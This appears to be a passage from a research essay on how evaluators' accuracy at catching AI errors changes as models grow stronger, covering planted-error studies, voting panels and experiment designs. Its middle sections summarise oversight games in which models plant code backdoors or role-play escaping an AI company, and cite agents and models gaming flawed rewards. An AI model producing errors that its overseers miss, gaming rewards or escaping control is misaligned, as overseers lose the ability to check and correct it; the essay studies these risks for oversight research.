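The formula extends the Rasch model, which psychologists use to separate a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of the questions. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) applies the Rasch approach to AI graders and assigns a difficulty to each response they grade, which combines $b$ and $s$ in one number. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which compares human annotators with AI judges, describes a "many-facet" version that adds terms for influences such as the rater's severity and the difficulty of the task. Recchia and colleagues also planned an analysis with separate terms for participants and questions. They paired each question only with an answer from GPT-4,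 so their question term also combines $b$ and $s$.

### Two wrong answers to one question

Wen and colleagues compared false positive rates only on questions that their model got wrong both before and after training, which holds the questions fixed. In the reading task, each question had only two options, so both versions of the model must have chosen the same wrong answer, and only the argument for it differed. This makes the reading result unusually good evidence that $s$ can rise. The programming comparison is less tightly controlled, because two wrong programs for the same puzzle can contain different bugs.

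Wrong answers can also differ in how many mistakes they contain. In *Guiding Through Complexity* (He, Yin and Peng, 2024), models learned mathematics from solutions by two teacher models, GPT-4o-mini and Command-R. About 90% of each teacher's solutions had the wrong final answer, but Command-R's had a larger share of faulty steps. The model trained on Command-R's solutions scored 12 percentage points lower on a standard test.

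The number of faulty steps should also affect how often evaluators catch wrong solutions. If an evaluator has a 30% chance of noticing each faulty step, she will catch 30% of solutions with one such step and 76% of solutions with four. A stronger model's wrong solutions could therefore be more sophisticated and harder to catch just because they contain fewer faulty steps, even if no single mistake is more convincing.

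Zhu and colleagues sorted wrong answers by whether a rater caught them without the explanation. This removes some of the effect of difficulty, but with only two groups, a stronger model's errors may still come from the hardest questions within each group. The sorting can also remove some of the difference in sophistication that researchers want to measure, because an absurd answer to a hard question goes into the easy group while a plausible one goes into the hard group.

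Researchers can also match questions on human ratings of their difficulty. *RIDE* (2025) reports a rank correlation of −0.52 between such ratings for mathematics problems and the accuracy of AI models. Squaring this figure implies that the ratings account for only about a quarter of the variation in how the problems rank by model accuracy. Among problems that people rate as equally hard, a strong model's failures will still be concentrated on certain ones. If those are also harder to check, matching removes only part of the confound. The ratings also measure how hard a problem is to solve, which may differ from how hard an answer is to check.

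Having several judges each evaluate several models shows whether a decline in accuracy depends on one peculiar judge. Wang did this on a small scale, and Zhou, Xu and colleagues did it with 15 judges and 15 models. Zhou, Xu and colleagues used only problems that every model sometimes got wrong, so question difficulty doesn't easily explain the steep decline they found, especially since difficulty had no consistent effect on error detection. But they didn't match the errors themselves. A strong model's rare error may be an odd slip or an unusually subtle mistake, while a weak model's wrong answers to the same problem may be typical of its work.

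### Planting the same error

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by planting the errors themselves. An early example is *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023), in which GPT-4 answered 40 general questions in 12 ways, with different lengths and kinds of mistake. Evaluators chose the better of two answers, and Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, which chess players use:

| Answer | Crowdworkers' rating | Experts' rating |
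|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| About three major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |

Crowdworkers rated the long answers with major errors above the short correct ones, and experts did the reverse. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga, for stress. The ratings don't show that crowdworkers missed the errors, since a rater could notice an error and still prefer the longer answer. GPT-4 also wrote the long and short versions separately, so they may not contain the same errors. Hosking and colleagues' comparison of cautious and authoritative answers has the same weakness.

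Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, controlled the errors more tightly. They began with sound explanations of moral judgements about pictured situations. Then they removed an important step, made the explanation contradict itself, or added an invented detail. Each of 800 people read one explanation and said whether it contained an error. Half the explanations ended in the verdict that a benchmark gives as correct, and half in the opposite one:

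| Explanation | People who reported an error, correct verdict | People who reported an error, incorrect verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

People were much better at spotting a contradiction than a missing step, perhaps because they can point to a contradiction but have to work out what is missing. Some readers may also have considered the missing step too obvious to need stating. Missing steps were the most common flaw in AI-written explanations that had no planted errors, so a test with equal numbers of each kind of planted error probably overstates how many real flaws people would catch.

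An incorrect verdict made people more willing to report an error, whether the explanation was flawed or sound, but not much better at telling the two apart. With contradictions, for example, the gap in error reports between flawed and sound explanations was 51 points when the verdict was correct and 55 when it was incorrect.

The same problem affects the study's main result about tone. Park and colleagues randomly gave each explanation a hedged, neutral or confident tone, and report "detection" rates of 50.4%, 47.0% and 40.5%. These figures appear to include the sound explanations, because they average about 46%, whereas people caught 58% of the planted errors overall. Some of the decline could be fewer false alarms. If the false alarm rate stayed the same, detection of planted errors must have fallen by about 13 points between the hedged and confident versions. If the false alarm rate also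 fell, the confident tone partly made people less inclined to flag any explanation, sound or not. The study also didn't show each planted error in all three tones, so it relies on randomisation to make the groups comparable.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, kept the errors the same and varied how the reasoning was presented. They tested 125 people on primary-school mathematics solutions, most with a planted mistake, using four formats. The detection rate was 73.5% for ordinary text and 85.6% for an interactive diagram, which people also checked slightly faster. Presentation can therefore make errors easier to find as well as harder. However, nine tenths of the solutions in the pool were wrong, and people who expect an error are likely to look harder for one than they would in ordinary use.

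In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 programmers judged short AI-written statements of what a piece of code should guarantee. Each statement had five versions, one without a comment and four with comments of varying accuracy. Programmers accepted 74% of the right statements and caught only 49% of the wrong ones, a Youden's J of 0.23. Comments gave no overall benefit. When a comment left out part of the statement's meaning, the odds of a correct verdict were 0.58 times the odds with an exact comment. That figure covers both right and wrong statements, so it doesn't measure missed errors alone. The evidence is also fairly weak (p = 0.037, with no correction for the other comparisons).

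Differences between the wrong statements were much larger. Only 10% of programmers noticed that one statement about the items two lists share would fail when an item appeared twice, while 82% caught the error in another statement. These are extreme cases with few verdicts each, but they show that when the compared errors come from different questions, differences between those questions could easily outweigh an effect of presentation.

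These planted-error experiments show that wording, format and the kind of error can change the detection rate. None of them compares the errors of weaker and stronger models, so they don't show how much these three factors change as models improve.

### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would swap errors between models. Researchers would find questions that an older and a newer model both sometimes get wrong, and have specialists locate the mistake in each wrong answer. They would then write each mistake into both models' solutions, which gives four wrong answers to every question:

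| | Older model's presentation | Newer model's presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Older model's mistake | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| Newer model's mistake | Version 3 | Version 4 |

Researchers could present an older and a newer model's mistakes in both models' styles. If evaluators caught fewer of the newer model's mistakes in both styles, the mistakes themselves would be harder to notice. If they caught fewer of both models' mistakes in the newer model's style, the style would be making mistakes harder to notice. Researchers should also include correct answers in both styles to measure any change in how often evaluators wrongly mark them as mistakes. Each evaluator should see only one version of a question, without knowing which model wrote the answer, and researchers should randomly give some evaluators twice as long as others.

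Researchers could then measure how often evaluators catch each model's ordinary errors on a normal mix of questions. Any decline beyond the one they found on matched questions would be mostly due to question difficulty.

The experiment would be a manageable size. If the newer presentation multiplies the odds of detection by 0.58, as incomplete comments did to the odds of a correct verdict in Kaufman and colleagues' study, a detection rate of 60% would fall to about 47%. The experiment would then need roughly 210 verdicts for each presentation to have an 80% chance of finding the difference. The same 420 verdicts could also be used to compare the mistakes. Adding 420 verdicts on right answers would bring the total to 840, which at ten minutes each would take 140 hours, close to the 150 that Wen and colleagues' human study took. The experiment would probably need more verdicts than this, since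 verdicts on the same question aren't independent.

Transplanting errors would be harder than recruiting evaluators. Some mistakes shape everything that follows, so transplanting them into another solution would change it completely. Specialists might also leave traces of their editing, so they should lightly edit the original versions too.

### Why the cause matters for remedies

If difficulty explains the decline, the natural remedy is better-qualified evaluators. Suppose specialists raise the detection rate on hard questions from 40% to 60%. The same gain in log-odds raises the rate on easy questions from 80% to 90%. Specialists would then catch 63% of Model B's errors, more than the original evaluators caught of Model A's. Developers could save money by sending them only the hard questions. Changing how the model is trained to present its answers would do little to reverse the decline,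 because presentation didn't cause it.

Experience alone may not give evaluators the skill they need. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that more experienced programmers judged the statements more accurately. Telling evaluators what to look for might be cheaper than hiring different ones. When Park and colleagues gave an AI judge a list of error types, it caught 79% of missing steps, compared with 31% without the list, and raised no more false alarms. They didn't test such a list on people.

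More skilled evaluators would also catch more errors if the outputs had become more sophisticated, since a higher $\theta$ in the model offsets a higher $s$ as well as a higher $b$. But the benefit might not last if developers train the next model on the new evaluators' verdicts, because training will favour whatever errors those evaluators miss, and $s$ can rise again. The difficulty of a question, by contrast, doesn't depend on who checks the answer. Where training is making errors more convincing, developers therefore need to change what they reward, or keep some evaluators' verdicts out of training so that they can still measure the problem.

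## Whether accuracy falls gradually or suddenly

If evaluators' accuracy falls gradually, developers have time to hire better ones or change how they train. If it falls suddenly, they may go on relying on verdicts that have become nearly worthless. The table shows invented error detection rates for five models, from the weakest to the strongest:

| Pattern | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
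|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Sudden drop | 80% | 79% | 78% | 42% | 40% |
| Late decline | 80% | 80% | 80% | 60% | 40% |

A study that compared only Models 1 and 5 would find the same fall, from 80% to 40%, in every row, so it could not show whether accuracy fell gradually or suddenly. Any comparison of one old model with one new one has this limitation, including Wen and colleagues' before-and-after experiment. Comparing neighbouring models can be worse, because a developer who tested only the first three models would find nothing alarming in the second and third rows.

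Random variation also makes it hard to tell whether accuracy falls gradually or suddenly. With 100 wrong answers per model, chance alone can move the difference between two neighbouring models by about 14 percentage points in either direction. A decline can also look sudden or gradual depending on what the horizontal axis measures. If detection falls by 7 points for every tenfold increase in model size, the decline is steady when plotted against size on a logarithmic scale, but a company that replaces its model with one 100 times larger will see detection drop by 14 points at once.

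### Oversight as a game

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) covered many levels of ability by treating oversight as a game in which one player, the Guard, tries to catch or contain the other, the Houdini. Fourteen AI models played both roles in nearly all the games, and no humans took part.

Each model received two Elo ratings based on its results, $E_G$ as a Guard and $E_H$ as a Houdini. The Guard's chance of winning is

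$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

| Houdini's lead in Elo points | Guard's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |

Under the Elo formula, every 400 points the opponent gains relative to the Guard divides the Guard's odds of winning by ten. The Guard's chance of winning falls fastest when the players are evenly matched, but even then it falls by only about 14 percentage points per 100 Elo points, so the decline is gradual.

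These leads measure skill at one game, which may rise faster or slower than general ability. Engels and colleagues used a model's Arena rating to measure its general ability and proposed a curve with three parts. Skill is flat while a model is too weak to really play, then rises in a straight line as general ability increases, and flattens again once there is nothing left to gain. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses, for example, always draw. The models' results roughly followed this curve in a simple counting game in which players add between one and four at a time and try to reach 21.

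For an evaluator whose own skill stays fixed, the curve predicts the late decline in the first table. Suppose she catches 90% of errors while models are too weak to produce convincing ones. If each point of general ability past the threshold adds one point of skill at misleading her, she will catch 84% after 100 points, 74% after 200 and 47% after 400. If each point adds three, she will catch 62% after 100 points and 22% after 200. Her accuracy never drops suddenly, but the long stable period gives no warning, and nobody can measure how steep the decline will be until it has begun.

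The four main games had quite different slopes:

| Game | The Houdini's aim | Stronger Houdinis | Stronger Guards | Nested oversight succeeds at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide among five villagers | Better | Better, with a steeper slope | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge of an assigned answer | No better | Better | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Plant a hidden flaw in a program | Much better | Slightly better | 10.0% |
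| Wargames | Escape from an AI company in a role-play | About the same | Better | 9.4% |

In nested oversight, a trusted model (the first Guard) checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. The last column covers chains whose final model is 400 points of general ability above the first Guard. Debate's 51.7% is barely better than chance, even though it is far higher than the figures for the other games, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

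Adding steps helps only in some games, because every step has to succeed. If equally able players are evenly matched and each point of ability adds one point of skill, a single step of 400 points succeeds 9% of the time, while two steps of 200 both succeed only 6% of the time (0.24 × 0.24). If the game instead gives the Guard a 400-point advantage over an equally able Houdini, one step succeeds 50% of the time and two steps both succeed 58% of the time. The published figures use the best number of steps for each game.

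The estimates for a 400-point gap also go beyond the data. The models' Arena ratings span only 274 points, so at least one model in any such pair would fall outside the range that Engels and colleagues tested. The fitted curves are also weak evidence against a sudden drop, because every shape they considered was made of connected straight lines, with no jumps.

The Houdini's win rate can also depend on more than how often the Guard misses an error. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini loses if the altered program fails its original tests or the hidden flaw doesn't work. Stronger Houdinis won more often because they produced more working backdoors. The Guards caught about the same share of working backdoors from stronger and weaker Houdinis.

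In Debate and Wargames, stronger Houdinis did no better than weaker ones. If human evaluation resembled those games, the accuracy of people whose ability stayed the same would not decline as AI systems improved. The comparison may not hold, because Wargames tests role-playing rather than real escapes, and Engels and colleagues used only 20 questions from each debate dataset.

### How a smooth decline can become a sudden one

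Developers often collect several verdicts on each output and take the majority. If the raters err independently, the majority's accuracy changes much faster than any one rater's:

| Accuracy of each rater | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% |

If the accuracy of each of 11 raters falls from 60% to 40%, the accuracy of their majority vote falls from about 75% to 25%. The early part of the decline is harder to see in the majority vote, whose accuracy falls by only 7 points when each rater's falls from 80% to 70%.

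The steep part of the decline requires most raters to be wrong, which can happen when answers are persuasive. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, evaluators' accuracy fell from 57% to 41.5% after the model was trained with the task-specific reward. If 11 such evaluators judged independently and decided by majority vote, their accuracy would fall from about 69% to 28%.

Real raters are not independent, however. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) describes a 2019 experiment in which people tried to tell machine-written product reviews from human ones. Individuals were right 66.6% of the time, and majority votes of five people were right 72.6% of the time. If the raters had been independent, majority votes of five would have been right 79% of the time, and even votes of three would have reached 74%.

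When evaluators make the same mistakes, voting is less likely to cause a sudden drop in accuracy. In the earlier example of visible and hidden errors, a single evaluator's detection rate fell from 76% to 43% and then 24% as training made hidden errors more common. A panel of 11 would catch nearly all the visible errors and almost none of the hidden ones, so its rate would fall from 80% to 34% and then 7%. The panel ends up much less accurate than one evaluator, but its detection rate falls only as fast as visible errors disappear.

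Accuracy can fall suddenly if all the evaluators rely on the same clue, such as an answer that contradicts itself. A model that stops providing that clue will fool them all at once, and adding evaluators who look for the same clue won't help.

Pass marks also turn small changes in accuracy into large changes in outcome. Suppose a developer plants 200 errors and trusts a team of evaluators only if they catch at least 140. A team with a true detection rate of 74% will pass about 91% of the time, and a team with a rate of 66% only about 13% of the time. The 8-point drop will probably reverse the developer's decision. Something similar happens when a verdict depends on many steps. An evaluator who judges each step of a 20-step proof correctly 99% of the time will get every step right in 82% of proofs. At 95% per step, she will do so in only 36% of them.

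Evaluators may also change how they check. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 developers who use AI agents to write software, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, Microsoft. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. Others treated passing tests as proof that code was correct, skimmed the agent's summary of its changes, or trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit".

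Suppose reading catches 70%, 65% and 60% of the errors in code from three successive models, while running a few tests catches 30% for each model. A developer who reads the first two models' code but only tests the third's will catch 70%, 65% and then 30%. Of the final 35-point drop, 5 points come from errors being harder to notice and 30 from the developer switching from reading to testing.

The interviews show that developers use these shortcuts, but not how many errors they miss as a result. Several developers used them to save time on large amounts of code, and some relaxed their checks because the software was only a prototype. None of them linked the switch to shortcuts to a particular level of model ability.

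Finally, a more capable model may discover a new way to score well. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained AI agents of different sizes on nine deliberately flawed rewards. More capable agents did worse at the true goal in five cases, and in four of those the drop was sudden. In one traffic simulation, the goal was short journeys but the reward was average speed. Smaller agents let cars merge onto the highway, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger agents stopped the merging cars, which kept highway traffic fast but left the drivers trying to merge stuck.

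These rewards were fixed formulas, and a human evaluator might well notice a car that never moves. But if a model began making a kind of error that no evaluator thinks to look for, the detection rate could fall just as abruptly.

### Why the average may still fall slowly

Each of these changes usually affects one task, panel or reviewer at a time. If detection falls from 90% to 20% on each of ten kinds of work, but a different new model causes each drop, the average falls by only 7 points per model. Differences between evaluators also make the average fall more gradually, since one developer may still be reading every line long after another has stopped. The average drops suddenly only if something affects many tasks at once, such as a new company-wide review policy.

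The fall in the AI judges' detection rates in Zhou, Xu and colleagues' comparison is consistent with a gradual decline. But these rates are averages over many problems, so accuracy on individual problems could have dropped sharply.

The same comparison did show a threshold, but in the judge's ability. On easy problems, judges' accuracy rose linearly with their ability to solve the problems themselves, until they could solve about 90% of them. Beyond that point, small gains in ability brought large gains in accuracy. On problems of medium difficulty the relationship was linear throughout, and on hard mathematics problems accuracy levelled off at about 65%. If people behave like these judges, an evaluator who is slowly losing her mastery of a subject might abruptly get worse at checking its easier problems.

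Kirchner and colleagues varied the capability gap by training the same model against AI judges of different sizes. Training went similarly with judges that had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the model's computing power, but became unstable with a judge that had used one ten-thousandth. When asked the age of a girl's father, for example, the model rambled about "useful concepts" and answered 385 dollars. This looks like a threshold, but a judge as large as the model also led to poor results, and Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out badly chosen training settings in either case.

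### What human data exist

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which people look for errors in three or more separate models' answers to the same questions. The fullest human curve concerns a different skill, telling AI writing from human writing. It comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. About 80 Americans per model read short news articles, some by people and some by the model, and said which they thought were which:

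| Model size (parameters) | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76% | 61% | 68% | 62% | 62% | 60% | 55% | 52% |

Guessing would score 50%, and people scored 86% on a deliberately bad model. A straight line through the scores for the eight models falls by about 6.5 points for every tenfold increase in size, and six of the eight scores lie within about 3 points of it. Accuracy dropped 15 points between the two smallest models but rose again for the next model up, so a researcher who had tested only the two smallest might have concluded that accuracy falls suddenly. People spent longer on the larger models' articles, so haste doesn't explain the decline.

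Accuracy also varied widely between articles. Only 12% of judgements were correct for the largest model's most convincing article, compared with 61% for its least convincing.

Accuracy on this test can't fall much below 50%, so it stays flat across newer models. In Loth, Kappes and Pahl's *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people couldn't reliably tell news by any of six models from human writing, even one with only 7 billion parameters. People had been 60% accurate on the version of GPT-3 of about that size. The two experiments differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that size is a poor way to compare the ability of models from different generations.

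Other human data also show gradual change or levelling off. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) reports that people found fake news from the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 credible about 66% of the time. For the 774-million and 1.5-billion versions, the rate was around 75%, similar to the rate for real New York Times articles. Researchers picked the best samples, so ordinary output would probably have seemed less credible. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) found that persuasiveness rises with the logarithm of a model's size, so GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were barely more persuasive than models a tenth as large or smaller.

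These curves make a smooth decline in error detection somewhat more plausible. But a reader can fail to recognise that an AI wrote an article and still notice a wrong date in it, and a credible or persuasive article may contain no errors.

Kirchner and colleagues had contractors judge whether one model's solutions were correct at the start of its training, after 3,000 steps and after 7,000 steps. The contractors' accuracy fell, but three stages are too few to locate a sudden drop, and the solutions became strange in a way that ordinary improvement might not produce. Steyvers and colleagues tested people on three models, but used different questions for each.

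### The study that is needed

A useful study would have human evaluators check answers from at least six models of clearly different strength, ideally from one family. Models with downloadable weights would be convenient because researchers can still run the old versions. The study would need the same controls as the error-swapping experiment in the previous section, above all questions that every model sometimes gets wrong, so that question difficulty doesn't affect how evaluator accuracy changes with model strength.

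Evaluators should also see the answers in random order. Loth and colleagues report that people's accuracy declined after about 30 judgements, but their participants averaged only 2.2 judgements each, so few can have reached 30.

Judging 100 wrong and 100 right answers from each of six models would require 1,200 verdicts, or 200 hours at ten minutes each. That would be enough to distinguish a 40-point drop in accuracy between two neighbouring models from a steady fall of 8 points per model. Detecting a less abrupt change would take several times as many verdicts. Having several evaluators judge each answer would show how much their errors overlap, so predictions of a panel's performance would not have to assume that those errors are independent.

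Researchers should also measure how well each evaluator does without seeing any model's answer, because Wang's results suggest that a judge's own quality may matter more than the capability gap. They should plot each kind of task separately before averaging. If they added every new model as it came out, using the same questions where possible, developers could notice a late decline as it begins.
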